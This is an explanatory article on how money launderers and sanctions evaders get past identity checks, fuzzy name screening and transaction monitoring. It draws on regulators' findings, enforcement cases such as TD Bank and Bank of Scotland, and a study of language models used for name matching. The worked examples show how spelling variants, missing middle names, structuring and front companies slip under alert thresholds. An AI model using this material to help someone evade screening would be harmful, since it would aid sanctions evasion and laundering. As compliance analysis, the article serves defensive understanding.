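# How launderers and sanctions evaders get past automated identity checks and sanctions screening

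## What do identity checks, sanctions screening and transaction monitoring do?

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. Sanctions are legal restrictions that governments use to cut off named people, companies or whole countries from money and trade. To combat laundering and sanctions evasion, most countries require banks and payment firms to establish who their customers are, refuse service to people on sanctions lists, and report transactions that look criminal. The international standard is a set of recommendations that the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, issued in 2012. These set out the duties but not how to carry them out (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025, *AMLGENTEX*), so practice differs a good deal from firm to firm.

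Firms use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what risk the customer poses. Sanctions screening compares customers, counterparties and payments with sanctions lists. Transaction monitoring searches customers' payments for patterns that suggest laundering. Each is a classifier, meaning a procedure that sorts cases into groups, in this case those to let through and those that need a closer look. Large firms do much of this work with software.

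### From application to report

Take a small importer who opens a business account from her phone. Her application, and later her payments, can pass through five stages.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | Rules or learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and face check | Photo of an identity document, selfie or short video | Pass, fail or referral | Software; staff in doubtful cases | Learned models for faces and forgeries, fixed rules for dates and numbers |
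| Sanctions screening | Names, birth dates, countries, payment messages, sanctions lists | Alerts for possible matches | Analyst | Mostly fixed matching rules |
| Transaction monitoring | Payments, cash deposits, customer profile | Alerts on unusual activity | Analyst | Mostly fixed rules, learned models at some firms |
| Alert review | The alert, the customer's file, outside information | Alert closed or escalated | Analyst, then a senior colleague | Human judgement |
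| Suspicious activity report | The case file | Confidential report to the authorities | Compliance staff | Human judgement |

Opening an account online in this way is called remote onboarding. Software extracts the text from the photographed document and checks simple rules, such as whether the document has expired and whether the check digits match the document number. Machine-learning models look for signs of tampering. Another model turns the portrait on the document and the selfie into two lists of numbers and measures how close they are. Liveness detection tests whether a real person is in front of the camera at that moment. If the importer passes, the bank has reason to believe that the document is genuine and that she is its holder, but it does not yet know where her money comes from.

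Her name then goes through sanctions screening. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes this in its *Wolfsberg Guidance on Sanctions Screening* (2019) as comparing one string of text with another. Banks screen customers when the relationship begins and again when lists or records change. They also screen payments, especially cross-border ones, before the money moves. Many systems use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two names are, so that near matches raise an alert as well as exact ones. One common method counts the single-character edits needed to turn one spelling into the other.

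Suppose the importer shares a first name and surname with a designated person, someone on an official sanctions list. The system raises an alert, and an analyst compares birth dates and addresses and clears her. Fixed rules do most of the matching. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Sanctions Screening* (2026), an article from a company that sells screening, describes AI as mainly supporting the matching by enriching data, sorting alerts and reducing false ones.

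Transaction monitoring starts once money moves. Textbooks divide laundering into placement (getting criminal money into the financial system), layering (moving it around to hide its origin) and integration (spending it as if it were clean). A typical monitoring rule, which banks call a scenario, looks for one sign of one stage, such as unusually large cash deposits into a business account or money that leaves soon after it arrives. Firms base many scenarios on typologies, which are patterns of financial crime that authorities document and publish.

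In practice, most monitoring systems run on rules, according to Östman and colleagues. Nahimana and Gaba (2026) write in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* that rules are common because supervisors can audit them and staff can explain them to supervisors. But they argue that fixed limits produce a great many false alarms, miss sequences of payments and networks of accounts, and adapt slowly when criminals change their methods.

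A learned model uses many features at once, such as the number of payments in the last hour, day and week, the balance of money in and out, and the number of different counterparties. It may be supervised, learning from past cases that people have labelled, or unsupervised, picking out unusual activity without labels. RegTech Analyst's *Wolfsberg calls for smarter suspicious activity monitoring* summarises the banks' own advice, which is to combine rules for well-defined risks, supervised models where good examples exist, and unsupervised models for behaviour that nobody has yet described.

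Banks rarely learn whether a customer was laundering money, so models are usually trained with past suspicious activity reports as labels. As Östman and colleagues note, these reports often contain an analyst's unconfirmed suspicion. A model trained on them learns what analysts found suspicious, which only partly overlaps with actual crime.

An analyst then reviews the alert. The reason for an alert raised by a rule is clear, though often crude. If a machine-learning model raised it, several factors may have contributed, and *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* suggests using large language models to summarise them for the investigator. The analyst can close the alert, ask the customer for an explanation or escalate the case.

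This stage can also fail. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) describes a wholesale bank that processed salary payments linked to work on ships associated with designated persons. Its analysts were under pressure to meet internal targets and had skipped the mandatory escalation.

When suspicion remains, the firm files a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the authorities. In the United States these go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to Thomson Reuters, US filings reached a record of more than 4.1 million in 2025, not counting follow-up reports on continuing activity. A report is not an accusation, nobody tells the customer about it, and the account may stay open.

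### Why most alerts are false

Most of these systems produce a score or measure an amount, and the firm chooses the alert threshold, the level at which a case goes to a human. A false positive is an alert on an innocent customer or payment. A false negative is a true case that raises no alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that raise an alert.

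When true cases are rare, a system can look accurate even though almost all of its alerts are false. Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 names, of which 10 are true matches. The system catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 names.

- Recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%.
- False positives are 1% of 999,990, or about 10,000.
- Precision is 9 out of about 10,009, or roughly 0.09%.

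An analyst would clear about 1,100 innocent people for each designated person found, because innocent names far outnumber designated ones, not because the system is careless. For half the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the system could wrongly flag only 9 of the 999,990 innocent names, about one in 111,000.

Real figures are at least as lopsided. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large US banks using 2017 data, put the median rate of true sanctions matches at 0.00004%, or four in ten million. If that rate counts everything the banks screened, true matches are 25 times as common in the worked example as at these banks. In monitoring, the same banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, one for every 25 alerts. The institute represents banks and argues that the present rules are outdated, so it has an interest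 in showing wasted effort, but its numbers fit what regulators see. Among UK firms that told the FCA they used automated or repeat screening, 95% had found no true match among their clients since 2022. This could be because very few designated persons hold accounts at those firms or because the screening misses them.

Davies' *Secondary Sanctions Screening* (2026), a consultancy's white paper, estimates that analysts spend 5 to 20 minutes on each sanctions alert. At that rate, the 10,000 false alerts in the example take between 830 and 3,300 hours of work. Suspicious activity reports take far longer each. A Bank Policy Institute survey, described in Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, found an average of 21.41 hours per report, against an official estimate of 1.98.

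The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. Suppose that in the example this cuts the share of innocent names flagged from 1% to 0.1% but lets three designated persons pass instead of one. The analysts' work then falls by nine tenths, and precision rises to about 0.7%.

A strict alert threshold can make most alerts correct while missing most of the laundering. Nahimana and Gaba trained models on a synthetic set of 9.5 million transactions, about 0.1% of them laundering, and deliberately set a strict threshold. On the test period of 1.43 million transactions, their best single model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct, a precision of about 0.89. But if laundering was as common in the test period as in the whole set, there were about 1,400 cases to find, and the model caught fewer than 5% of them.

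Managers see false positives every morning as a queue of alerts to review, but they don't see false negatives, and nobody knows how many there are. The Wolfsberg Group's 2025 definition of recall reflects this, since it counts only *known* instances of suspicious activity. A bank can therefore measure its precision quite well, but it can measure its recall only by checking activity that fell below the alert threshold.

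*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018) describes how U.S. Bank capped its transaction monitoring alerts between 2009 and 2014 based on staffing rather than risk. Employees investigated small samples of transactions that fell just outside the limits, and regularly found that more than 25% of them, and once as many as 80%, should have led to a suspicious activity report. Compliance staff asked for lower thresholds and more people, but the bank instead ended the testing and hid the caps from its regulator. When it later re-examined six months of transactions, it generated 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports.

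A high threshold is reasonable if sampling below it turns up nothing suspicious, because it then saves analysts' time without missing suspicious activity. At U.S. Bank, sampling below the threshold did turn up suspicious activity.

### The opponent

The errors described so far arise by accident, from spelling and arithmetic, but some customers cause errors on purpose. Evasion means changing one's behaviour or data so that a working classifier gives the wrong answer. Three groups have reason to try it.

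Launderers need accounts that stay open, because they have a steady flow of money to move. They can change the amounts, the timing, the type of transaction and the names on the accounts. Fraudsters who open accounts under false identities often need them only briefly, to draw credit or pass on stolen funds. They change the identity document, face and personal details they present. Sanctions evaders want to keep using the financial system after a government has listed them. They can change which names appear on an account, a company or a payment. They also have an advantage over the other two groups because the list they must avoid matching is public.

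Launderers and sanctions evaders get different feedback at each stage. They often learn within minutes whether an application has succeeded, and they can tell whether a payment has arrived or got stuck. They can't see an alert that an analyst closes or a suspicious activity report, so a launderer may go for months without knowing whether the bank has noticed anything.

Someone who fails at the first stage loses little by trying again, but retrying is riskier at later stages because the account holds money that can be frozen. Testing a system repeatedly to learn what it lets through is called probing, and it can span several banks. Each institution sees only its own transactions and shares little with the others, as Östman and colleagues point out, so a refusal at one bank seldom counts against the same person at the next. In its charges against TD Bank, the Justice Department (2024) describes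 a launderer, Da Ying Sze, who had tried numerous financial institutions and found TD's policies by far the most permissive. He put most of his money through TD, and his network moved about $474 million there between January 2018 and February 2021.

### Three ways to get through

A launderer or sanctions evader who gets past these checks has usually done one of three things. None of them triggers an alert, so they look the same in the bank's records, but each needs a different fix.

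One way to get past these checks is to alter an input so that it scores lower. A different spelling can bring a name's similarity score under the threshold. Splitting a large sum into smaller transactions, known as structuring or smurfing, keeps each one below the amount that triggers a rule. The relevant facts are still in the data, and a better classifier or a lower threshold could catch them. Even so, the Wolfsberg Group concedes in its 2019 guidance that screening will never find everything, because there are so many ways to change a text without changing its meaning. In the FCA's tests, firms' systems did worse on slightly altered names than on exact ones. One retail bank kept processing payments for a newly designated person because its rules for sound and spelling did not recognise legitimate variants of the name. The FCA does not suggest that the customer had disguised anything, but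 an evader could have exploited the same gap.

Another way to get past the checks is to supply data that doesn't reveal the crime. The account is in the name of a relative or a shell company, or the payment message mentions only an innocent-looking intermediary. The classifier may score this data correctly and still miss the crime. The FCA gives the example of a wholesale bank that let through a payment for controlled goods bound for Russia because a logistics company in a third country obscured the destination. Stricter name matching would not have helped, since there was no Russian name to match. The bank discovered the problem when its transaction monitoring flagged a repeat payment between the same parties and staff reviewed the history. Catching such cases takes more information, such as who owns a company, where a ship has been and what other banks know.

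The last way past these controls is to use transactions they don't check. TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automated monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the IRS release *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). According to the Justice Department's charges, a group of shell companies deposited more than $122 million in cash into one account without triggering an automated alert. The bank had earlier switched off its monitoring scenario for large cash deposits by businesses, which would have produced about 161 alerts on that account. The group then moved the money to its other accounts at the bank, using a type of transfer that the scenarios for fast-moving funds did not cover.

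TD's identity checks had similar gaps. Some branches issued debit cards to another network after seeing only photocopied passports, or no identification at all, and employees took bribes to open accounts. Better matching algorithms or monitoring models would not have fixed these problems. Fixing them would have taken money and staff, and the bank was holding its budget flat. In September 2019, several TD managers acknowledged that other banks had tightened their policies and that the people those banks had shut out were coming to TD.

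## How does sanctions name matching work, and how often does it miss altered names?

Sanctions screening software has less information than the other checks do, often only a name. Names are poor identifiers because many people share the same one, and someone whose name comes from Cyrillic, Arabic or Chinese script can lawfully have several spellings in Latin letters. A bank that flags only exact matches will miss many of those spellings.

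### How software compares two names

Most systems start by cleaning both names to remove trivial differences. The software converts them to lower case, removes punctuation and extra spaces, and replaces common abbreviations with full words, so "Ltd" becomes "Limited". In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) wrote 17 replacement rules for company names and 37 for addresses. They warn that such rules can also add errors, because "St." may mean "Street" or "Saint".

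Names in other scripts also have to be transliterated into Latin letters, which can be done in several accepted ways. The Russian first name Дмитрий can become Dmitry, Dmitri, Dmitriy or Dmitrii, and the letter я can become ya, ia or ja. A screening system can convert these equivalents to one form before comparing names, or it can store each known spelling of a listed name as an alias. If it does neither, the fuzzy matching has to recognize the different spellings as the same name.

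The fuzzy measure that counts edits is called edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one name into the other. Three edits matter more in a short name than in a long one, so the software usually converts the count into a similarity between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ number of characters in the longer name)

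"Dmitry Ovsyannikov" and "Dmitrii Ovsiannikov" are two ways of writing the same Russian name. Changing the y in the first name to i, adding a second i and changing the y in the surname to i makes 3 edits. The longer version has 19 characters, counting the space, so the similarity is 1 − 3/19, or 0.84. The pair raises an alert at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.85.

Lowering the threshold to 0.80 creates false matches. "Wei Li" and "Wei Lu" have different surnames, but they differ by one edit over six characters, a similarity of 0.83. Edit distance alone can barely distinguish two spellings of one long name from two unrelated short names.

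Extra words lower a match score more than altered letters do. If a sanctions list has "Professor Anna Keller" and the customer's record has "Anna Keller", the ten missing characters bring the similarity down to 0.52. In the FCA's tests, titles and suffixes pushed scores below firms' alert thresholds. Some firms had removed titles inconsistently or merged them into the name when they loaded the UK list.

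Middle names cause the same problem. If the list had "Dmitry Petrovich Ovsyannikov" and the passport "Dmitrii Ovsiannikov", matching them would take at least 11 edits. The longer name has 28 characters, so the similarity would be 0.61.

For this reason many systems split names into parts. One method, called token sort, puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before comparing them, so that "Ovsyannikov, Dmitry" and "Dmitry Ovsyannikov" match. Another, token set, gives more weight to the words that both names share, so a missing middle name doesn't count against a match as long as the other words match exactly. In the Russian example no word matches exactly, so the missing middle name counts in full. A system that compares each part separately and allows for a missing one works better here, and would score the two first names at 0.71 and the two surnames at 0.91.

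Jaro-Winkler similarity averages three fractions: the share of the first name's characters that have a match in the second name, the same share in the other direction, and the share of matched characters that are in the same order. For each opening letter the names share, up to four, it then adds a tenth of the gap between that average and 1. "Dmitry" and "Dmitrii" have five matching characters, all in the same order, so the fractions are 5/6, 5/7 and 1, which average 0.85. The bonus for four shared opening letters raises the score to 0.91.

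Edit distance gives the same two first names a score of 0.71, so a threshold of 0.85 would raise an alert under one measure but not the other. A bank can't tell how strict its screening is from the threshold alone. The bonus helps match names that vary at the end, as many Russian names do. It doesn't help match "Evgeny" and "Yevgeny", two spellings of one name that differ at the first letter.

Phonetic comparison reduces each name to a code for its sound. Soundex, a method more than a century old, keeps the first letter and turns the consonants after it into digits. Both "Dmitry" and "Dmitrii" become D536, and both surnames become O125, so the two spellings match exactly. But the English surname Dunderdale also becomes D536, so a bank that relied on Soundex alone would get many false alerts. Systems often combine measures. According to Allen and Hatfield, the search tool of the Office of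 Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which publishes the main US sanctions lists for the Treasury, uses edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and a phonetic method.

### Birth dates, thresholds and exceptions

Secondary data, especially birth dates, can settle most doubtful matches. In the earlier example, a bank that screens a million names gets 10,000 false alerts. If customers' birth dates were spread evenly over 60 years, there would be about 21,900 possible dates, and on average fewer than one of the 10,000 falsely flagged customers would share the listed person's birth date by chance. The bank could then set a low threshold for name matches, because comparing birth dates would clear nearly all the false alerts.

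This works only if birth dates are recorded, and the FCA found customer records in which they were missing, incomplete or placeholders. If one record in 20 had no usable date, about 500 of the 10,000 alerts would still need other evidence. A bank also can't require an exact match, because a government sometimes knows only a listed person's year of birth or has the date wrong.

Each bank then has to choose a threshold and be able to defend it. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, looked at how they did this in its first round of screening tests. Most could explain their settings, according to its *Feedback from Thematic Reviews of AIs' Sanctions Screening Systems* (2018), where "AIs" means authorised institutions, or banks. A few relied so heavily on their software supplier that they couldn't give clear reasons for specific settings, and a few were unsure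 whether their systems included certain sanctions lists.

Banks also keep suppression lists, or "good guy" lists, of customers whom analysts have already cleared, so that the same false match doesn't come up every night. The lists save a lot of work, but an entry that nobody reviews could hide a true match later. The HKMA asked banks to record a reason for every entry and to review the lists regularly.

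### The Bank of Scotland case

On 6 February 2023, a British citizen whom the UK had put on its sanctions list on 31 December 2020 opened a personal current account at Halifax, a trading division of Bank of Scotland, part of Lloyds Banking Group. The customer used a UK passport as identification, and the bank's sanctions screening raised no alert.

The UK Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), which enforces financial sanctions, later fined the bank. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* gives the differences between the names on the passport and the sanctions list: one changed and one added character in the first name, one changed character in the surname, and a missing middle name. It describes the character changes as common equivalents in English renderings of Russian names.

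OFSI doesn't name the customer or print either spelling, but "Dmitry Ovsyannikov" and "Dmitrii Ovsiannikov" differ in just the way it describes, apart from the middle name. The score of 0.84 shows how screening can miss a pair like this. The bank's matching algorithm and threshold are not public, however, and its software may have scored the real pair quite differently.

Lloyds also screened customers against a commercial list of politically exposed persons (PEPs), people whose public positions make them a higher risk for corruption. That list contained the spelling in the passport, and the screening produced an alert the next day, 7 February. Staff began reviewing the alert on 20 February. The reviewer learned from news coverage that the customer was a designated person, but wrongly concluded that both the UK and the EU had since removed the customer from their lists, when only the EU had.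 The bank's procedures did not explicitly tell staff to pass every possible sanctions connection to the sanctions team, and the account stayed open.

Between 8 and 24 February the bank processed 24 payments worth £77,383.39. Four brought in £76,000 from another account at Bank of Scotland, and the other 20 were outgoing payments totalling £1,383.39. Of the incoming money, £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February, after the reviewer had found out who the customer was. The bank restricted the account on 24 February because of an internal investigation into a related account.

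Lloyds told OFSI of a possible breach on 10 March 2023 and made a formal disclosure six days later. OFSI judged the case "serious", the lower of its two categories. It halved the penalty from £320,000 to £160,000, about twice the value of the payments, because Lloyds had made a prompt voluntary disclosure.

OFSI blames the matching failure on two gaps and thinks closing either one might have prevented it. The software did not reconcile the changed characters, and neither Lloyds nor an outside supplier had added enough known variants to the sanctions list. Adding an alias helps only with a spelling somebody has already recorded, while a rule that treats "ya" and "ia" as equal helps with any Russian name containing either, including variants nobody has recorded, but raises more false alerts. Lloyds already had the alias in its PEP list but had not copied it to the sanctions list, which OFSI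 counted against the bank.

The spelling that the screening missed came from a genuine British passport, and OFSI doesn't suggest that the customer chose it to deceive the bank. But as in the FCA's retail bank case, an evader could have used the same gap.

In this case the automated PEP check worked, but the people reviewing its alert missed the match. OFSI's blog post on the case, *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), tells firms that automation is not a safety net, but it might be fairer to say that neither the automated check nor the human review could be relied on to catch the other's mistakes.

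### What supervisors found when they tested

A penalty case shows only one miss, so to learn how often systems miss, a supervisor has to test them with names for which it already knows the right answer. The usual design combines what the United Arab Emirates' central bank (CBUAE) called control tests and manipulated tests in an earlier review of its own. Control tests use listed names exactly as they appear on the list, and a failure usually means that the name never got into the system. Manipulated tests use listed names that an algorithm has altered, and a failure suggests a problem with the fuzzy matching or the threshold.

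A good test also counts false alerts, since a system that flags everyone would pass both parts. In its 2017 tests, the HKMA measured how many matches each test name triggered, assessed whether staff could handle that number on an ordinary working day, and compared each bank with its peers (McGlynn, 2018, *Seminar on Thematic Review of AIs' Sanctions Screening Systems*).

Of the four supervisors that reported on screening systems in the first half of 2026, only the FCA published percentages. In its tests, 90% of alerts correctly identified the sanctioned party when names matched exactly, and 75% did when names differed slightly, for example in spelling.

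It is tempting to conclude that firms miss a quarter of slightly altered names. But the FCA's wording describes a share of *alerts*, and a name that raises no alert doesn't appear in that share at all. Two systems with the same score could perform very differently, as these invented figures show:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered names fed in | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts raised | 1,000 | 400 |
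| Alerts that identify the right party | 750 | 300 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 75% | 75% |
| Share of altered names caught | 75% | 30% |

Read literally, the figures are closer to precision (the share of alerts that are correct) than to recall (the share of sanctioned names that are caught), and the true miss rate could be well above 25%. The FCA may simply have meant that 75% of its test names produced a correct alert, which would fit its remark that firms were "generally effective" at spotting exact names. The findings don't include the number of names or alerts, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right. *FCA Sanctions Screening Findings 2026*, by AML Analytics, which sells screening tests, concludes that many systems fail to detect sanctioned parties, but the percentages can't establish this if read literally.

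Performance improved over the course of the programme, which is good news but means that the averages mix earlier and later results.

The FCA identified several reasons why screening systems missed names. Some systems excluded one-word names, or names containing digits, by default. Some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without raising an alert. These names never received a similarity score, so changing the threshold would not have helped. Several firms had to ask their supplier why a name had failed. Lists from outside suppliers also contained errors and omissions, and only about two-thirds of the firms in the FCA's proactive work loaded list updates within a day. One wholesale bank's filter recognised ships' names only with certain prefixes or in certain formats, so it missed payments that gave the plain name of a vessel linked to a designated person.

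Hong Kong's results sound better. The law firm Clifford Chance's weekly digest, *International Regulatory Update* (2026), covers the HKMA's *Thematic Review of Sanctions Screening Systems* (2026), published on 16 March. It reports that banks' systems generally met the rules and were operating within industry benchmarks, but gives no detection rates. Such benchmarks compare banks with one another, so a bank can be within them and still miss many names if the others do too.

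The areas for improvement in Hong Kong were governance, testing, list management and the use of AI. In its industry slides, *Regulatory feedback and updates* (2026), the HKMA asks banks to have independent experts test their systems, to set the frequency of testing according to risk, and to promptly fix any problems the tests find. AML Analytics' *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* adds that the regulator wants tests at least once a year. That is only a minimum, because the HKMA told banks in 2018 that testing once a year or less often was not enough.

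The same AML Analytics article quotes the other two reviews. The Gibraltar Gambling Commissioner, who supervises the territory's online gambling companies, reported on 9 June 2026 that performance on manipulated names was "significantly weaker" across the sector. Some companies missed even exact entries from the sanctions list, and one licence holder's screening was so ineffective that it led to a regulatory settlement. The Commissioner also found that the same technology gave "materially different results" depending on how a company had configured it. This fits the arithmetic above, where the choice between a threshold of 0.80 and 0.85 decides whether the same two names match.

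The UAE's Capital Market Authority started its review on 16 February 2026, according to *Regulatory Update Middle East, February 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the compliance consultancy Waystone. The review covered 46 systems. AML Analytics reports that the systems did well on exact names, but results varied in harder cases, including alternative forms of a name and different Latin spellings of Arabic names.

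The three supervisors that described results for altered names, in banking, gambling and securities, all found that systems performed worse on them than on exact names. The size of the drop is uncertain, and the results can't be compared across countries because the test names, alterations and firms all differed. The tests also share a limit, because an algorithm that makes small changes to listed names produces a fair sample of typing errors and transliterations but doesn't simulate a person who tries another variant when one fails. Against that person, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of several attempts gets through, which is higher than the miss rate for a single name.

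### Why firms find almost no true matches

According to the FCA, firms' annual returns for 2024–25 show that 95% of the UK firms with automated or repeat screening had found no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none among the payments they screened.

We can't tell from the 95% figure whether the software misses designated persons or there are hardly any to find, as a rough calculation shows. The earlier survey of large US banks put true matches at about four in ten million. If this rate applied to customers and a typical firm had 100,000 of them, the firm could expect 0.04 true matches, and about 96% of such firms would find none even with perfect screening. If the software missed half of all designated persons, about 98% would find none.

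| | Perfect screening | Screening that misses half |
|---|---|---|
| Expected true matches found per firm | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Firms that find none | 96% | 98% |

The two cases differ by two percentage points, but the result depends far more on the number of customers and on how rare designated persons are, and both of those inputs are guesses. The US rate counts only the matches that banks found, and it covers everything they screened, payments as well as customers. The calculation does show that a clean record is almost no evidence that a firm screens well.

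It also explains why firms can run a broken system for years without noticing. A broken fraud model soon leads to losses, but a broken sanctions filter looks the same as a working one on most days. In one of the FCA's cases, a data feed between two internal systems failed at a wholesale bank, and a set of transactions went unscreened for an extended period. Routine monitoring missed the failure, and the bank discovered it only in a later internal review.

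Firms often discover missed names late. Of the suspected breaches that firms reported to the FCA in 2025, 35% concerned activity from earlier years, down from 48% in 2024. Some breaches happen even when the software catches the name. At one retail bank, the software raised alerts on a newly designated person, but the bank released transactions before anyone restricted the accounts. More than a quarter of firms took three to five days on average to close a name alert. That may be too slow, because customers sometimes move their money out shortly after a government lists them.

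### Can language models do better?

Large language models are an obvious candidate for name matching because they have some knowledge of how people write names. Allen and Hatfield compared them with the older methods on 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists, covering ten countries.

Each name or address appeared in four pairs. One pair was identical and one was obviously unrelated. The two hard pairs were close matches, one referring to the same entity, such as "Mellat Insurance Company" and "Mellat Ins. Co.", and one referring to different entities, such as "Mellat Insurance Company" and "Mellot Insurance Corp." OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the variants in small batches so that the researchers could check them. Each method made 2,756 comparisons.

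The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four families (Claude, Llama, Mistral and Nova), asking for a score from 0 to 100. They compared the models with several fuzzy methods at thresholds of 80, 85, 90 and 95. The larger models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more true matches. The smaller models produced 80% fewer false positives and found as many true matches as the best fuzzy method. The 11% is a relative gain, so if the fuzzy method had caught 80 matches out of 100, the larger models would have caught about 89.

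Much of the improvement in detection came from cleaning the text. On raw text, the language models found 40% more matches than the average fuzzy method. After Allen and Hatfield applied their replacement rules, the gap shrank to about 17%, and to 11% against a method that picks and weights several fuzzy measures. The language models' reduction in false positives hardly changed. A bank that can't afford language models can therefore get much of the improvement in detection by cleaning its data.

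Speed is the main obstacle to using language models for sanctions screening. The larger models took about three minutes to make 400 comparisons, roughly 25,000 times as long as the fuzzy methods, which took about seven milliseconds. At 0.45 seconds per comparison, a bank would need 75 minutes to check one payment against a list of 10,000 names.

Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade of checks. The software first looks for an exact match, then runs a fuzzy comparison. It rejects pairs that score below 45, accepts those above 98 as matches, and sends only the rest to a language model. This cut the running time of the larger models by 45% without losing accuracy, and with the fastest model the time per comparison fell to about an eighth of a second. That may still be too slow for instant payments, but it would be fast enough for opening accounts.

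Language models can also review alerts that the old software has already raised. A model would take the same 75 minutes to review the 10,000 false alerts in the earlier example, while analysts would need at least 830 hours. If the 92% reduction carried over, about 800 false alerts would be left. It is far from certain that it would, because half of the pairs in the test were true matches, while in real screening almost none are.

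The test did not cover deliberate evasion. GPT-4o was prompted to propose plausible variants, and Allen and Hatfield's examples are mostly abbreviations, rearrangements and punctuation changes. No one adjusted a name after seeing its score.

The researchers labelled "Mellot Insurance Corp." and "Mellat Insurance Company" as different companies, so a model is scored as correct for rejecting the pair. In ordinary business that is usually right, since similar names usually belong to different companies. But a sanctioned firm trying to disguise itself might also change a single letter and the company suffix. A model that is very good at rejecting near matches could be worse at catching such a firm than a crude edit-distance rule, and a test with these labels would score the rejection as a success.

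The language models' scores cluster near 0 and near 100, which is why changing the threshold made so little difference in the test. With fuzzy matching, a bank that learns it has missed a pair scored at 0.84 can lower its threshold to 0.80. But if a language model has scored the pair at 5, no practical threshold will catch it. The bank could also have trouble explaining the model's score, whereas anyone can count three edits between two names by hand. In its slides, the HKMA asks for transparent logic and quality checks where banks use AI in screening.

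Allen and Hatfield also left out personal names, because comparing sounds across languages was beyond the scope of their study, and all ten countries in their test mainly use the Latin alphabet. They note that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on OFAC's lists, and that cleaning rules are less reliable for names from those languages. Their results therefore don't cover the kind of name that got past Bank of Scotland. A language model can very likely recognize Dmitry and Dmitrii as the same name, and models have improved since this test in 2025. But measuring how much that would help a bank would require a test on transliterated personal names, with birth dates included and somebody actively trying to get through.

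## How do sanctioned people and firms avoid appearing under their own names?

Every method described so far compares a name in a bank's records with a name on a list, so it works only if the listed name appears in the records in some form. Suppose ten sanctioned people have money passing through a bank, four under their own names and six through relatives' accounts or companies. A perfect name matcher would find four of the ten, a recall of 40%. The same matcher would score 100% in a supervisor's test, which uses only listed names and altered versions of them.

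The FCA listed seven behaviours from the suspected breaches that firms reported to it. The left-hand column below paraphrases them, and the other two columns are based on how screening works.

| What customers or counterparties did | Why name screening misses it | Data that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Moved money out soon after a designation | The alert may come, but too late | Times of the listing and of each payment |
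| Used ownership chains, relatives or close associates | Someone else's name is on the account | Ownership records, family and business ties |
| Used third parties, intermediaries or correspondent banks | The payment message names only the go-between | Earlier steps in the payment's route |
| Routed money through crypto or e-money wallets | A wallet need not carry a name | The wallet's past transactions |
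| Withdrew cash to carry to high-risk countries | Cash leaves no record of who receives it | Size and timing of withdrawals |
| Misdeclared goods or their end use | The offence lies in the goods | Customs codes, the buyer's line of business |
| Supplied false or incomplete trade documents | The papers name innocent parties | Ship movements, genuine sample documents |

The designated person's own name is certain to be on the account only in the first row, where faster list updates and alert reviews would help. The cases in the other rows require data that a name screener doesn't have.

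The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) arrived at much the same categories from different cases. Its *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) deals with people who raise and move money for weapons of mass destruction. Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Report on Proliferation Financing & Sanctions Evasion* (2025) lists the study's four typologies as intermediaries, hidden ownership, virtual assets and shipping. FATF (2025) reported that only 16% of the countries it and its partner bodies had assessed showed high or substantial effectiveness against such schemes.

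### How the schemes look to a bank

An account in a spouse's or friend's name belongs to a real person with a genuine passport, so it passes the document and face checks. A bank can't treat every relative of a designated person as a front, so it needs evidence about whose money is in the account. None of the FCA's case studies concerns a relative. In the Bank of Scotland case, however, an investigation into a related account prompted the bank to act after its screening and its review of the PEP alert had both failed. OFSI doesn't say who held the related account.

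Companies make it easier to hide, because one person can control many of them. In October 2026 the US Treasury designated A7, a Russia-linked payment network, as a significant transnational criminal organisation. Meduza (2026), an independent Russian news outlet, describes the network's "Sub-Agents" as foreign shell companies. A bank that screened for "A7" would not find them. FinCEN therefore proposed banning certain transfers involving the subagents themselves, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026). Such a ban would work only if banks could identify the subagents, and a network can set up new ones.

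An intermediary can hide a sanctioned bank as well as a sanctioned person. In one of the FCA's cases, customers of a payments firm received card top-ups that looked like ordinary credits from third parties. The money came from designated Russian banks and had passed through several payment processors. The firm's investigators concluded that someone was using the processors deliberately to hide its origin. They blocked the processors, froze the balances and reported the matter. Correspondent banks, which handle payments on behalf of other banks, face the same difficulty because they see the payment message but usually don't know the customers at either end.

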